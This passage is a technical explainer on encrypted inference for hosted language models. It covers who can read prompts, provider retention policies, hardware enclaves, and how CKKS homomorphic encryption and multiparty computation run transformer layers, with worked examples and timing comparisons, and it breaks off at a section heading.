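# Encrypted inference for language models and the loss of content inspection

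## Who can read a prompt sent to a hosted model

Most people who use a large language model use a hosted one, which a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, called the provider, runs in a data centre. The user types a prompt into an application, which sends the text to the provider and returns the model's answer. Encrypted inference runs the model without any single server ever holding the prompt or the answer in readable form. It relies on two branches of cryptography, homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation. Hardware enclaves have a similar aim, but they decrypt the prompt inside a sealed part of the machine that the machine's operator cannot look into.

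Whether providers can read prompts affects misuse detection as well as privacy. Providers find misuse largely by having software, and occasionally staff, read what users send and what the model answers.

### An ordinary request

A prompt leaves the user's device encrypted with TLS, the protocol that also protects online banking. TLS protects the prompt only in transit. The server that receives it decrypts it, turning ciphertext (encrypted data) into plaintext (readable data). That server may not belong to the company that made the model. OpenAI, for example, has the network company Cloudflare end TLS connections to its United States and European addresses inside the chosen region.

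Two kinds of server need the prompt in plaintext, according to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025). An API server receives the prompt, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own number) and handles most of the request's logic. An inference server runs the model on accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). Any program with enough rights on either machine can read the text, and so can an engineer able to inspect its memory.

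What the inference server computes is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, give a compact outline. Each token becomes a list of numbers, so the prompt becomes a matrix with one row per token. A layer of the model multiplies this matrix by three learned weight matrices to get queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and then computes attention:

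$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^T$ scores each token's relevance to every other. Softmax exponentiates the scores in a row and divides by their total, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one, and the multiplication by $V$ mixes the tokens' values in those proportions. A layer does this several times in parallel. A small feed-forward network follows: two more matrix products with a smooth nonlinear function between them. Normalisation steps keep the numbers in range by subtracting each row's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After the last layer the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the server picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again for the next. So as not to recompute the keys and values of earlier tokens each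 time, it stores them in a KV cache. Matrix products need only additions and multiplications, which suit encrypted data fairly well. The exponentials, the divisions and the choice of a token suit it badly.

A provider may keep the text of a prompt after the model has answered it. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or it is necessary to protect others. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are models that label content as allowed or not. Some features store additional data for purposes other than abuse monitoring. Keys and values that the server computes from the prompt can also stay cached in encrypted form on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours.

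The last group that may read a prompt is the provider's own staff. Anthropic bars employees from reading conversations on its consumer plans by default, unless a user has consented by giving feedback or designated members of its Trust & Safety team need to enforce the usage policy. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* explains that a few people who work on training may also see chats that users have released for model improvement, after the company has unlinked the chats from the users' identities. Anthropic also encrypts stored conversations, which helps protect them if someone steals a disk, but a provider that holds the keys can still read them.

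### Not keeping the text, and not being able to read it

Business customers can often get zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls this "a clear promise". The server still decrypts every prompt, and automated safety checks evaluate every interaction. The provider also still keeps for manual review any images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

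A promise of zero retention has real value, as a copyright suit by The New York Times and other publishers showed. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user or a privacy law called for deletion (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*, 2025). The usual 30-day limit stopped applying to most ChatGPT plans. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Customers with zero retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no copy of their data to preserve.

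A provider can withdraw a promise of zero retention. From 9 June 2026 Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its Mythos-class models, its most capable, including for organisations that had until then worked under zero retention (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, 2026). The rule was meant to catch misuse that shows only across many requests. Regulated industries objected, and less than three months later the company backed down, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). The replacement will hold monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until it is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on two of the models (Anthropic, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). OpenAI reserves the right to end zero retention on particular models for specific customers, with written notice.

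Customer-controlled storage and customer-held keys limit who can open a stored prompt, but they do not protect it while the model is computing on plaintext. Making the provider unable to read prompts is stronger protection because it does not depend on what the provider later decides. As De Poorter (2026) writes in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, "a promise cannot prevent an acquisition, a change in terms or a breach". His company, Belfort, sells an alternative to such promises, but the point holds because a server that never had the key can give a court or a thief only ciphertext.

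Users can keep their prompts private by running a model on their own computer. But Lim and colleagues point out that the developer may not release the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and that many users lack the hardware. The remaining designs run the model on someone else's machines.

### An enclave

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), even the operating system cannot read an enclave's memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and the enclave can produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which code it is running.

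In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré at Stanford built a prototype from an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. The user's device and the enclave first agree on a fresh key for the session. The device then requests an attestation, which the chips sign with keys that their makers burnt in at the factory. It checks the signature and compares a hash of the enclave's software, a short fingerprint of the code, with the value it expects. It sends the encrypted prompt only after these checks. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model on unencrypted tokens and encrypts the answer before it leaves. Because the model doesn't compute on ciphertext, the method adds less than 1 per cent of extra delay for a model of 32 billion parameters with long prompts. The enclave has to include the GPU because prompts and intermediate values also pass through its memory, as the model company Cohere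 notes in its *Confidential Computing Primer*.

Plaintext therefore exists on the provider's premises, and the user trusts the chip makers to keep it sealed. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their demonstration also required trust in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which ran closed-source code in the virtual machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list other ways the protection can fail, including side channels (leaks through timing or memory access), physical attacks, theft of the attestation key and a compromised build system that slips extra code into the enclave. Because an attestation shows which program is running but not whether it can be trusted, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that every party be able to audit the source code and to reproduce and compare the builds.

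In June 2025 Anthropic published, as early research, a design meant to protect users' data and prevent theft of the model's weights. The API server is outside the sealed area and can read prompts, because it decrypts each request, processes it and encrypts it again. The inference server handles only ciphertext, which it passes to a small "trusted loader" on a separate virtual machine. The loader decrypts the request, hands it to the accelerator and encrypts the result. A security chip measures each stage of the loader's start-up, and a keyserver releases the decryption keys only if the measurements match software that Anthropic's engineers have reviewed and signed. Not all accelerators support confidential computing, so Anthropic relies on its cloud suppliers for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. Whoever runs the keyserver decides which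 software is trusted, and the company was exploring keyservers managed by outside parties. An enclave can also run a content check, and Anthropic suggested that the loader might one day require a safety classifier's signature before running the model.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, claims that the provider of such a service could not read queries or hand them over under subpoena. This is true of past queries if the hardware is secure and the code keeps no readable copy. A court could still order the operator to change the code, but the new version would have a different hash, and a client that checks hashes would refuse to connect.

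### Homomorphic encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server run any computation on encrypted data without the decryption key. If $\text{Enc}(x)$ is the encryption of a prompt $x$ and $f$ is the model, the server can compute $\text{Enc}(f(x))$ from $\text{Enc}(x)$ without access to $x$ or $f(x)$.

The user's device generates a secret key and keeps it. From that key it also makes public evaluation keys, which the server needs to compute on this user's encrypted data. In the systems that Lim and colleagues survey, the device splits the prompt into tokens and turns them into vectors before encrypting them. The server then applies its unencrypted weights to the encrypted vectors, and the device decrypts the result. The prompt and the result exist in plaintext only on the user's device. The user has to trust that nobody can efficiently solve certain problems about high-dimensional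 lattices, and also has to trust the software on the device that makes and guards the key.

Whether a host can read encrypted prompts depends on who holds the key in that deployment. Belfort opened Bel-0, an encrypted chatbot, to the public on 30 November 2026. Clubic's *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions* reported that creating a set of keys takes an hour, so the demonstration uses a single set for everyone, which Belfort stores. The company can therefore read every conversation in the demo.

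Centrum.cz's *Vznikla AI, která dokáže odpovídat na otázky, aniž by je přečetla* credits the cryptographer Craig Gentry with showing in 2009 that fully homomorphic encryption could work. In 2017 Jung Hee Cheon and colleagues published CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers. Most encrypted language models now use it. The first protocols for private inference on transformers appeared around 2022. In 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic still judged the method too immature for inference at scale, and Lim and colleagues call existing systems "far from practical deployment".

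### Multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a function jointly without revealing their inputs to each other. It usually works by secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking parts. To share the number 7 between two servers, working modulo 100, a device might draw 62 at random and send it to the first server, then send 45 to the second. Neither server can learn anything about the 7 from its own number, but adding the two gives 107, which is 7 modulo 100.

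A user's device splits the whole prompt in this way, and the model's owner can split the weights too. Each server can add shares on its own, but the servers must exchange masked messages to multiply. Each returns its share of the answer, and the device combines them. There is no decryption key in the usual sense, and each server would need the other's share to recover the prompt. Plaintext appears only on the user's device, provided that the servers do not collude. The mathematics does not prevent the two operators from pooling their shares, and the user might never find out, so the protection depends on choosing operators with different owners and interests. In another arrangement, the user's device and the provider are the two parties, which removes the risk of collusion but gives the device far more computation and network traffic. Many systems combine MPC with homomorphic encryption.

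Cryptographers distinguish two levels of protection against dishonest parties. Semi-honest security covers parties who follow the protocol but study everything they receive. Formally, a simulator given only such a party's own input and output could have produced all the messages the party saw, so the party learned nothing more from them. Malicious security also covers parties who break the protocol, for instance by sending false values to get a revealing reply. Semi-honest security is suited to a curious company or a later leak of one server's records, but it doesn't cover an intruder who rewrites a server's software. Collusion is a separate risk, because two servers can follow every step correctly and still pool their shares afterwards.

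Under homomorphic encryption, a server that runs the wrong computation still cannot read the prompt, as long as it learns nothing about what the user decrypts, but it could secretly substitute a cheaper model. A zero-knowledge proof can address this by showing that a particular model produced an output. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. The verifier always accepts an honest proof of a true statement and has only a negligible chance of accepting a false one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* puts the slowdown from proving a model's output at several orders of magnitude. A zero-knowledge proof alone does not hide the prompt from a server that already has it.

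In all four designs the provider normally also learns which account sent a request, when, and roughly how large it was.

| Design | What the provider sees of the text | Who can decrypt | What the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosting | Prompt and answer, during processing and often in logs | The provider | The provider's policy and security |
| Enclave | Ciphertext outside the enclave; the code inside reads plaintext | The attested enclave and the user | Chip makers and the audited code |
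| FHE | Ciphertext and evaluation keys | The user | The mathematics and the user's own device |
| MPC | One random-looking share per server | The user, or all the servers together | Servers that do not collude |

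## How a language model runs under homomorphic encryption

CKKS, the homomorphic encryption scheme behind most encrypted language models, lets a server only add encrypted numbers, multiply them and shift their positions within a ciphertext. The server must compute everything else in a transformer, including the exponentials and divisions in softmax, by combining these operations. Designers spend much of their effort on how to order the numbers within a ciphertext, because a poor order can add more time than the arithmetic takes.

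### Arithmetic in CKKS

CKKS encrypts a whole vector of numbers at once. The scheme works on polynomials with integer coefficients, so the user's device first encodes the vector as a polynomial. It applies a form of the Fourier transform, multiplies the result by a large number $\Delta$, called the scale, and rounds to integers. Adding or multiplying two of these polynomials adds or multiplies their vectors position by position, and each position is called a slot. The scale sets the precision, so a scale of 100 keeps about two decimal places. Real systems use a scale of around $2^{41}$, or about two trillion.

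To encrypt the encoded vector $m$, the device draws a random polynomial $a$ and a polynomial $e$ of small random errors. If $s$ is the secret key, the ciphertext is the pair $(a, b)$ with

$$b = -a \cdot s + m + e \pmod Q$$

where the modulus $Q$ is a very large integer at which the coefficients wrap around. Anyone who holds $s$ can compute $a \cdot s + b$, which equals $m + e$. Without $s$, recovering $m$ means solving a lattice problem called ring learning with errors, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The errors make the problem hard, and they stay in the data. CKKS treats them as rounding errors, so its results are always approximate.

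To add two ciphertexts, the server adds their parts. Multiplication takes more steps. Each ciphertext stands for an expression of the form $a \cdot s + b$, so the product of two ciphertexts contains an $s^2$ term. The server removes this term with one of the user's evaluation keys, in an operation called key switching. The product also carries a factor of $\Delta^2$, because each input carries a factor of $\Delta$. The server restores the original scale by dividing by $\Delta$, which is called rescaling, and this shrinks the modulus by the same factor. Each multiplication therefore uses up part of the modulus, or one level, and a ciphertext at level 0 cannot be multiplied again.

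A rotation shifts the contents of all slots by a chosen number of places, and contents that pass the end wrap round to the start. It uses up no level, but it needs key switching, with a separate evaluation key for each distance. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), whose *FESC* system combines homomorphic encryption with multiparty computation, note that key switching dominates the running time of CKKS on a GPU.

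Bootstrapping restores a ciphertext's levels. The server reinterprets a level-0 ciphertext under the full modulus, which adds an unknown multiple of the small old modulus to every coefficient. To remove these multiples without decrypting anything, the server moves the coefficients into the slots, evaluates a polynomial that approximates the remainder after division by the old modulus, and moves the results back. These steps use CKKS multiplications, so bootstrapping uses up many of the levels it restores.

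The parameters that Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, chose for Llama-3-8B, an openly released model with 8 billion parameters, show the sizes involved. Their polynomials have $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ coefficients, which gives 32,768 slots, and the modulus has 1,763 bits. Two polynomials with 1,763 bits per coefficient would come to 28.9 megabytes. No ciphertext is that large, however, because part of the modulus serves only key switching, which needs extra primes of its own. The part that ciphertexts use has about 53 bits at the bottom and 41 for each level, with 13 levels for the model and 15 for bootstrapping:

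$$53 + 28 \times 41 = 1{,}201 \text{ bits}$$

Key switching takes up 562 bits, almost a third of the modulus. The remaining bits limit a ciphertext to 19.7 megabytes, the size it reaches at the start of bootstrapping. After bootstrapping, it has 13 levels and takes up 9.6 megabytes. At level 0, it takes up less than one megabyte. The 32,768 numbers it holds would take up 64 kilobytes in the 16-bit format common for ordinary models.

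The running times of the operations differ even more than the sizes. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, Yu and colleagues measured 0.04 milliseconds for an addition at level 13, 0.18 for a multiplication by unencrypted numbers, 0.61 for a rotation and 0.82 for a multiplication of two ciphertexts. Bootstrapping to that level took 126 milliseconds, about as long as 200 rotations. A rotation at level 1 takes 0.16 milliseconds, so designers try to do the heavy computation when few levels remain.

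### A dot product by hand

Suppose the user's device encrypts the vector (1, 2, 3, 4) and the server holds the unencrypted weights (2, 0.5, −1, 3). The exact dot product is 2 + 1 − 3 + 12 = 12. This toy version has four slots and a scale of 100, and encryption adds errors of 1, −1, 0 and 1 to the encoded input.

| Step | Contents of the four slots |
|---|---|
| Encrypted input | 101, 199, 300, 401 |
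| Multiply by the encoded weights 200, 50, −100, 300 | 20,200, 9,950, −30,000, 120,300 |
| Rescale: divide by 100 and round | 202, 100, −300, 1,203 |
| Rotate a copy two places to the left | −300, 1,203, 202, 100 |
| Add the copy | −98, 1,303, −98, 1,303 |
| Rotate a copy one place to the left | 1,303, −98, 1,303, −98 |
| Add the copy | 1,205, 1,205, 1,205, 1,205 |

The device decrypts 1,205 and divides by the scale to get 12.05. The server performed one multiplication, two rotations and two additions, using one level, without access to any number in the right-hand column. The rotations are necessary because CKKS has no other way to combine numbers from different slots. Each rotation doubles the number of terms in the sum, so a vector of 4,096 numbers, the width of Llama-3-8B, needs twelve rotations.

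### Weight matrices

Most of a transformer's arithmetic multiplies the tokens' encrypted vectors by the server's unencrypted weight matrices. Computing one dot product per output number would take about 49,000 rotations for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The usual method goes along the matrix's diagonals instead:

$$Ax = \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} D_k(A) \odot \rho^k(x)$$

Here $\rho^k(x)$ is the vector $x$ rotated by $k$ places, $D_k(A)$ is the $k$-th diagonal of the matrix, wrapping around at the edge, and $\odot$ multiplies slot by slot. Each output number builds up in its own slot, so the server never has to add across slots. The standard baby-step giant-step method cuts the number of rotations from $d$ to roughly $2\sqrt{d}$. The server prepares a few short rotations of $x$, reuses them for every group of diagonals, and moves each group's sum with a single long rotation.

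How well this works depends on packing, the arrangement of a matrix's or vector's numbers in the slots. When a model generates text, it handles one new token at a time, and a vector of 4,096 numbers occupies only an eighth of Cachemir's slots. Yu and colleagues fill the rest with shifted copies. If the vector is (1, 2, 3, 4) and there are eight slots, the server turns

$$(1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 4, 0) \quad\text{into}\quad (1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 1)$$

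Every other slot, starting with the first, now holds the vector, and the slots between hold the same vector rotated by one place, so one multiplication covers two diagonals. At full size, it covers eight. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then takes 512 multiplications and 52 rotations, compared with 4,096 multiplications and 375 rotations for an older method that pads the vector with zeros. The result has unwanted numbers in seven out of eight slots. Clearing them separately would take a multiplication by zeros and ones, which would use up a level, so Cachemir combines this step with the next multiplication that the model needs anyway.

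Even when the weights are unencrypted, the server must encode them as polynomials before it can multiply a ciphertext by them. This overhead was barely noticeable in THOR, a system that Moon and colleagues published in 2025 for BERT-base, which is much smaller than Llama-3-8B. THOR packs several diagonals from several attention heads into one ciphertext, and it avoids some ciphertext rotations by rotating the weights in advance. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, adapted this layout to Llama-3-8B and found that each layer needed 425,984 separate weight polynomials. In their profile, preparing these polynomials took 28 of the 44 seconds needed for a layer's matrix products.

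The THEMIS system keeps the tokens' vectors in the same arrangement from layer to layer, so one encoded diagonal can be used with several ciphertexts. In the model's first layer, this cut the time needed to prepare the weights from 30.3 seconds to 1.1 seconds. The encrypted arithmetic became only 2.4 times faster.

CryptoLab, a South Korean company, uses a different method in its version of Llama-2-7B. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the server moves the numbers out of the slots and into the polynomial's coefficients before multiplying by weights. The encrypted product then reduces to ordinary matrix products on the integers inside the ciphertexts, which existing libraries compute very fast. The server multiplies at the lowest levels, where the integers are smallest, and moves the numbers back into slots as part of a bootstrapping that the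 ciphertext needs anyway.

### Attention

Multiplying by the weights gives queries, keys and values that are all encrypted, so attention has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts twice, once for the scores $QK^T$ and once for the weighted sum of values. Layout matters here too, because the scores may come out in an order softmax cannot use, and softmax may return an order that does not fit the values. In a THOR-style layer for Llama-3-8B, Fan and colleagues measured 9.9 seconds for the scores and another 0.85 seconds for rearranging the softmax output. THEMIS arranges queries, keys and values so that each step produces the order the next one needs. It computes the scores in 0.34 seconds and skips the rearrangement.

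CryptoLab's system reduces the problem by encrypting only the last 128 of up to 4,096 tokens. The user has to put general instructions and background first, where the server can read them, and the confidential part at the end. The server computes keys and values for the public tokens in the ordinary way. It still has to score every encrypted token against all the public ones, and these scores are encrypted. Bootstrapping so many scores would be very slow, so Park and colleagues redesigned the matrix product to use one level instead of three. The new product leaves its result in a shifted order, and they choose the shifts so that the order is correct after the second product.

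### Polynomials for softmax, activation and normalisation

Because CKKS can only add and multiply, every function the server evaluates must be a polynomial or a series of polynomial steps. Llama needs substitutes for softmax, the SiLU activation $x/(1+e^{-x})$ in the feed-forward network, and the normalisation. The normalisation divides a vector by its root mean square, which requires an inverse square root.

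A polynomial can approximate such a curve closely only over a limited interval. For SiLU, Park and colleagues use the interval from −16 to 16, or −24 to 24 for a few coordinates with unusually large values. They aim for 12 bits of precision, an error of $2^{-12}$ (about 0.00024). They chose that target by simulating encrypted inference in plaintext. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed at 6.13 for Llama-3-8B with errors of $2^{-12}$ but rose to 6.33 with errors of $2^{-9}$.

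Longer intervals and smaller errors require higher-degree polynomials, which use more levels. For SiLU at the 12-bit target, Fan and colleagues needed an average degree of 64, or about six levels. When they allowed SiLU an error of 0.02, the average degree fell to 23. Perplexity in a plaintext test was 12.79 with either setting, compared with 12.67 for the exact functions. The test covered only 1,016 tokens, and their paper is an unfinished draft that leaves the perplexity of the encrypted run blank. Yu and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B with their approximations had a word-level perplexity of 8.83 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the same as the original model.

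Softmax is the hardest of the three. Its exponential spans a huge range, and afterwards every weight has to be divided by the total. Both THEMIS and CryptoLab's system use a method that Cho and colleagues published in 2024, which first makes the scores small and then restores their size by repeated squaring. It relies on the identity

$$\text{softmax}(2x)_i = \frac{\text{softmax}(x)_i^2}{\sum_j \text{softmax}(x)_j^2}$$

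The server first shifts the scores down by a constant, which does not change the softmax. An ordinary program would subtract the largest score, but finding a maximum requires comparisons, so the server uses an estimate that the designers worked out beforehand from sample texts. If the shifted scores are 0 and −4, the server divides them by 4 to get 0 and −1, so the polynomial that approximates the exponential only has to cover the interval from −1 to 0. The approximate exponentials are 1 and 0.368. The server squares these and divides by their sum, which gives 0.881 and 0.119, the softmax of 0 and −2. Squaring and dividing by the sum again gives 0.982 and 0.018, the softmax of 0 and −4.

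The division takes a lot of computation, but each row of scores needs only one divisor per round. The server collects the divisors in a few ciphertexts, computes their inverse square roots with high-degree polynomials, and bootstraps only these ciphertexts. CryptoLab's version squares twice and needs eight levels for the scores, compared with 13 in Cho and colleagues' original.

Some designers change the functions instead of approximating them closely. In *ELLMo*, Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues (2026) replace the maximum in softmax with a statistical estimate and postpone divisions in the normalisation. They report up to 46 per cent less bootstrapping and an accuracy loss of 0 to 1.5 per cent, but they tested it on BERT-Tiny, a model far smaller than Llama. In *EncryptedLLM*, De Castro, Escudero and colleagues (2025) also compared approximations of activation functions. Their system runs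 GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, and its forward pass on a GPU was over 200 times faster than their CPU baseline.

### When a value leaves its interval

A polynomial approximation quickly diverges from the function it replaces outside the interval it was designed for. If the interval runs from −1 to 1 and the degree is 64, the highest-degree term is about 450 times larger at 1.1 than at 1. Iterative methods also fail on inputs outside their range. For example, Newton's method finds $1/a$ by repeating $x \leftarrow x(2 - ax)$. Starting from a guess of 1, the steps for $a = 0.5$ give 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992, which approach the right answer of 2, but for $a = 3$ they give −1, −5 and −85.

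An ordinary program could check for this and switch to another method, but a server working on ciphertexts cannot read the value. The error therefore spreads through the remaining layers, and the user decrypts nonsense.

Designers guard against this by measuring activations on sample texts and adding a margin. Fan and colleagues widen the observed range by a factor of 1.2. They compared two general collections of English text and found no overall difference in range, except at some positions in some layers. They note that calibration cannot guarantee that every input stays within the range. The obvious risk is from prompts unlike either collection, such as computer code or text in rare languages.

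The more powerful remedy is to make extreme values rarer. Language models produce a few enormous activations when certain special tokens first appear. Park and colleagues put such tokens before every prompt and compute their keys and values once, in plaintext. This lowered the largest input to the normalisation step from 2,244 to 7.65. They also multiply the weights by rotation matrices, which spread a large value in one coordinate across many others without changing the model's output. The server merges these geometric rotations into the weights in advance, so they add little or no computation during inference.

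Like a polynomial, bootstrapping works properly only within a fixed interval, here −1 to 1, so CryptoLab's server divides each slot by its expected maximum beforehand and multiplies by the same number afterwards. Exceeding the interval does less harm than it does with a polynomial. A value 50 per cent above its expected maximum loses only about one more bit of precision.

### Where bootstrapping falls

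A Llama layer needs far more successive multiplications than one ciphertext can take, so the server must bootstrap several times per layer. In Cachemir's schedule, the vector for a new token enters the layer at level 4. Computing the query, key and value uses one level, encoding the token's position uses another, and computing the scores uses the last two. The server then bootstraps to level 9 for softmax, to level 7 before the output projection (the matrix that combines the attention heads), and to level 13 for SiLU. It bootstraps to level 7 again before the final normalisation, after which the vector is back at level 4 for the next layer.

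Bootstrapping also happens outside these four places. Yu and colleagues measured 1.78 seconds of bootstrapping per layer on the GPU, which means at least 14 bootstrapping operations at the speeds they give for a single one. The others must fall inside the nonlinear functions, where their method also allows bootstrapping.

Their planning program bootstraps only at level 0 and never restores more levels than the next steps need, two rules they derive from how long the operations take. They credit this with cutting bootstrapping time by a factor of 1.98. Their own breakdown does not support that, since it shows 360 seconds of bootstrapping per layer on a CPU both with and without the new placement. The factor of 1.98 matches a different measurement, the time the planning program takes to run. The new placement does make the whole layer about 9 per cent faster, because other operations run at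 lower levels.

### Generating text

The steps so far produce one token. To generate more in a reasonable time, the server needs an encrypted KV cache. Yu and colleagues estimate from operation counts that adding even a simple cache to THOR's method would make a layer 39 times faster.

Such a cache grows with each token, but earlier packings assumed matrices of fixed size, so a new row could disrupt the whole layout. In Cachemir, the weight multiplication produces a new token's key vector with its entries in every eighth slot. The server shifts these entries into free slots and adds them to the latest cache ciphertext, which can therefore hold the keys of eight tokens. It spreads each value vector over many ciphertexts so that the weighted sum of values has the spacing needed for the next weight multiplication. For Llama-3-8B, the cache for 1,024 tokens takes up 8,192 ciphertexts and about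 17 gigabytes. Each ciphertext is only about 2 megabytes because the server keeps it at a low level.

After the last layer, the server holds an encrypted score for every token in the vocabulary and has to pick one. Finding the highest score takes a long series of comparisons, each of which requires evaluating a compute-intensive polynomial. Newer methods draw a token at random according to the probabilities, as ordinary chatbots do. Lim and colleagues describe one based on running totals, which two groups proposed in 2025. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The server draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the first token whose total exceeds it, so 0.6 selects the second. Hyperion, a system by Lim's group, does this with much less computation than picking the maximum.

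The chosen token is encrypted, and the server needs its vector to begin the next step. An ordinary server looks the vector up in a table. A server working on encrypted data cannot identify the right row, so it has to multiply the whole table by an encrypted list that contains a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all others. Lim and colleagues still regard fully encrypted text generation as an open problem, because nobody has combined the cache, the choice of token and the vector lookup in one efficient system. The published timings exclude the step of choosing a token. Park and colleagues state this, and Cachemir's figure of under 100 seconds per token is the time for one layer multiplied by 32.

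Alternatively, the server can return the encrypted scores to the user's device, which decrypts them, picks a token, looks up its vector and sends that back encrypted. This avoids the hardest steps, but the device has to stay online for the whole answer. The user also receives the scores for the entire vocabulary, which reveal more about the model than the chosen token would.

The two arrangements also differ in how an answer ends. A model finishes by producing a special end token. With a round trip, the user's device detects this token and stops, and the server can count the tokens in the answer. If the server picks the tokens under encryption, it can't detect the end token, so it has to produce a fixed number of tokens, and the user discards anything after the end token. With a limit of 500 tokens, a one-word reply then takes as much computation as a full page.

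### Shortcuts that depend on the data

Under homomorphic encryption, the server cannot read the prompt, so it performs the same operations whatever the prompt contains. It cannot save time as ordinary software does, by checking the data and skipping unnecessary steps. Zhu and colleagues' definition of security requires the number of steps, the length of every loop and the degree of every polynomial to be public and fixed in advance, so that running time reveals nothing about the text.

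Mixture-of-experts models lose the most from this. Many of the largest current models replace the feed-forward network with a set of parallel networks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. A model that uses eight of its 128 experts per token does a sixteenth of the work of running them all. Under encryption, the router's choice is a ciphertext that the server can't read, so the server would have to run all 128 experts and multiply most of the results by an encrypted zero. Approximating the router's selection would also use further levels.

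The provider could let the user's device decrypt the choice of experts and tell the server which ones to run. That would require a round trip between the device and the server in every layer, and it would leak information about each token, since the choice of expert depends on the text. THOR, Cachemir, THEMIS and CryptoLab's system all avoid this problem by running dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the resources needed to run a large mixture-of-experts model under encryption.

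### Where the time goes

The table gives the time for one layer in seconds. The THOR column is for Fan and colleagues' adaptation of THOR to Llama-3-8B, not the original system for BERT-base.

| Part of the layer | THOR layout | THEMIS | Cachemir | CryptoLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work measured | 128-token prompt | 128-token prompt | One new token | One new token |
| Hardware | One H100 | One H100 | One A100 | Eight RTX 4090s |
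| Query, key and value products | 5.71 | 1.09 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Scores, softmax and mixing of values | 11.70 | 1.40 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Output projection | 5.42 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Feed-forward network | 27.24 | 4.32 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Normalisation | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.02 | Within the rows above |
| Bootstrapping | 5.10 | 2.30 | 1.78 | Within the rows above |
| Layout changes and other work | 5.48 | 1.28 | 0.39 | None listed |
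| Total | 60.87 | 11.12 | 3.02 | 1.03 |

Only THOR and THEMIS can be compared directly, because they did the same work on the same hardware with the same cryptographic parameters. THEMIS saves the most in the feed-forward network, which has the widest matrices and had needed the most weight polynomials. What remains is spread fairly widely, with the feed-forward network accounting for 39 per cent and bootstrapping for 21 per cent.

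Bootstrapping takes 59 per cent of Cachemir's running time. Cachemir processes a single token, so its matrix products are small, but bootstrapping a ciphertext takes the same time whether it holds numbers for one token or many. In CryptoLab's system, attention takes 61 per cent of the time, including bootstrapping, which is consistent with each new token attending to about 4,000 earlier ones. When the system processes the prompt's 128 encrypted tokens, a layer takes 2.66 seconds, and attention accounts for 57 per cent of that.

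THEMIS may owe some of its speed to weaker encryption. For polynomials of a given size, a larger modulus gives more levels but makes the underlying lattice problem easier to solve. Cachemir's modulus has 1,763 bits, including the primes for key switching, and meets the usual standard, under which an attack should take about $2^{128}$ steps. THEMIS uses polynomials of the same size, but its modulus has 2,243 bits (60 at the bottom and 59 for each of 37 levels) before any primes for key switching. Fan and colleagues do not state a security level, but THEMIS is probably below that standard. The comparison with THOR is still fair, because both ran with these parameters. To meet the standard, though, THEMIS would need either larger polynomials or a smaller modulus, which would require more frequent bootstrapping.

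A different encryption scheme might speed up the products inside attention. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Matrix Arithmetic* (2025), Craig Gentry and Y. Lee proposed a scheme in which matrix multiplication is a basic operation, whereas CKKS has to build a product of two encrypted matrices from slot-by-slot multiplications and rotations. Park and colleagues suggest using the new scheme for the ciphertext products in their system, which take a significant share of the total time and come in batches that suit it, but they have not tried it yet. In Cachemir it could save little, since the two attention products take only 0.13 of the 3.02 seconds per layer.

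## How a language model runs under multiparty computation

Parties that run a model under secure multiparty computation (MPC) can compare two numbers exactly, which CKKS cannot do, but they have to exchange messages at almost every step. Designers therefore try to reduce the number of rounds (exchanges the parties must finish before continuing) and the number of bytes the parties send.

### Adding and multiplying shares

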